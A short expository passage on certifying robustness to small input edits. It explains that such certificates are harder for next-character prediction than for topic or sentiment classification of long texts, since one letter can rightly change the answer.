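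Small edits can change the correct answer. This problem is smaller for long texts, where one letter seldom changes the topic or the overall opinion. It is much greater for next-character prediction, where proving that the output never changes would often prove that the model ignores a letter it should use. A suitable certificate would cover only edits that leave readers expecting the same next character, and a program would need a model of how people read to list those edits.
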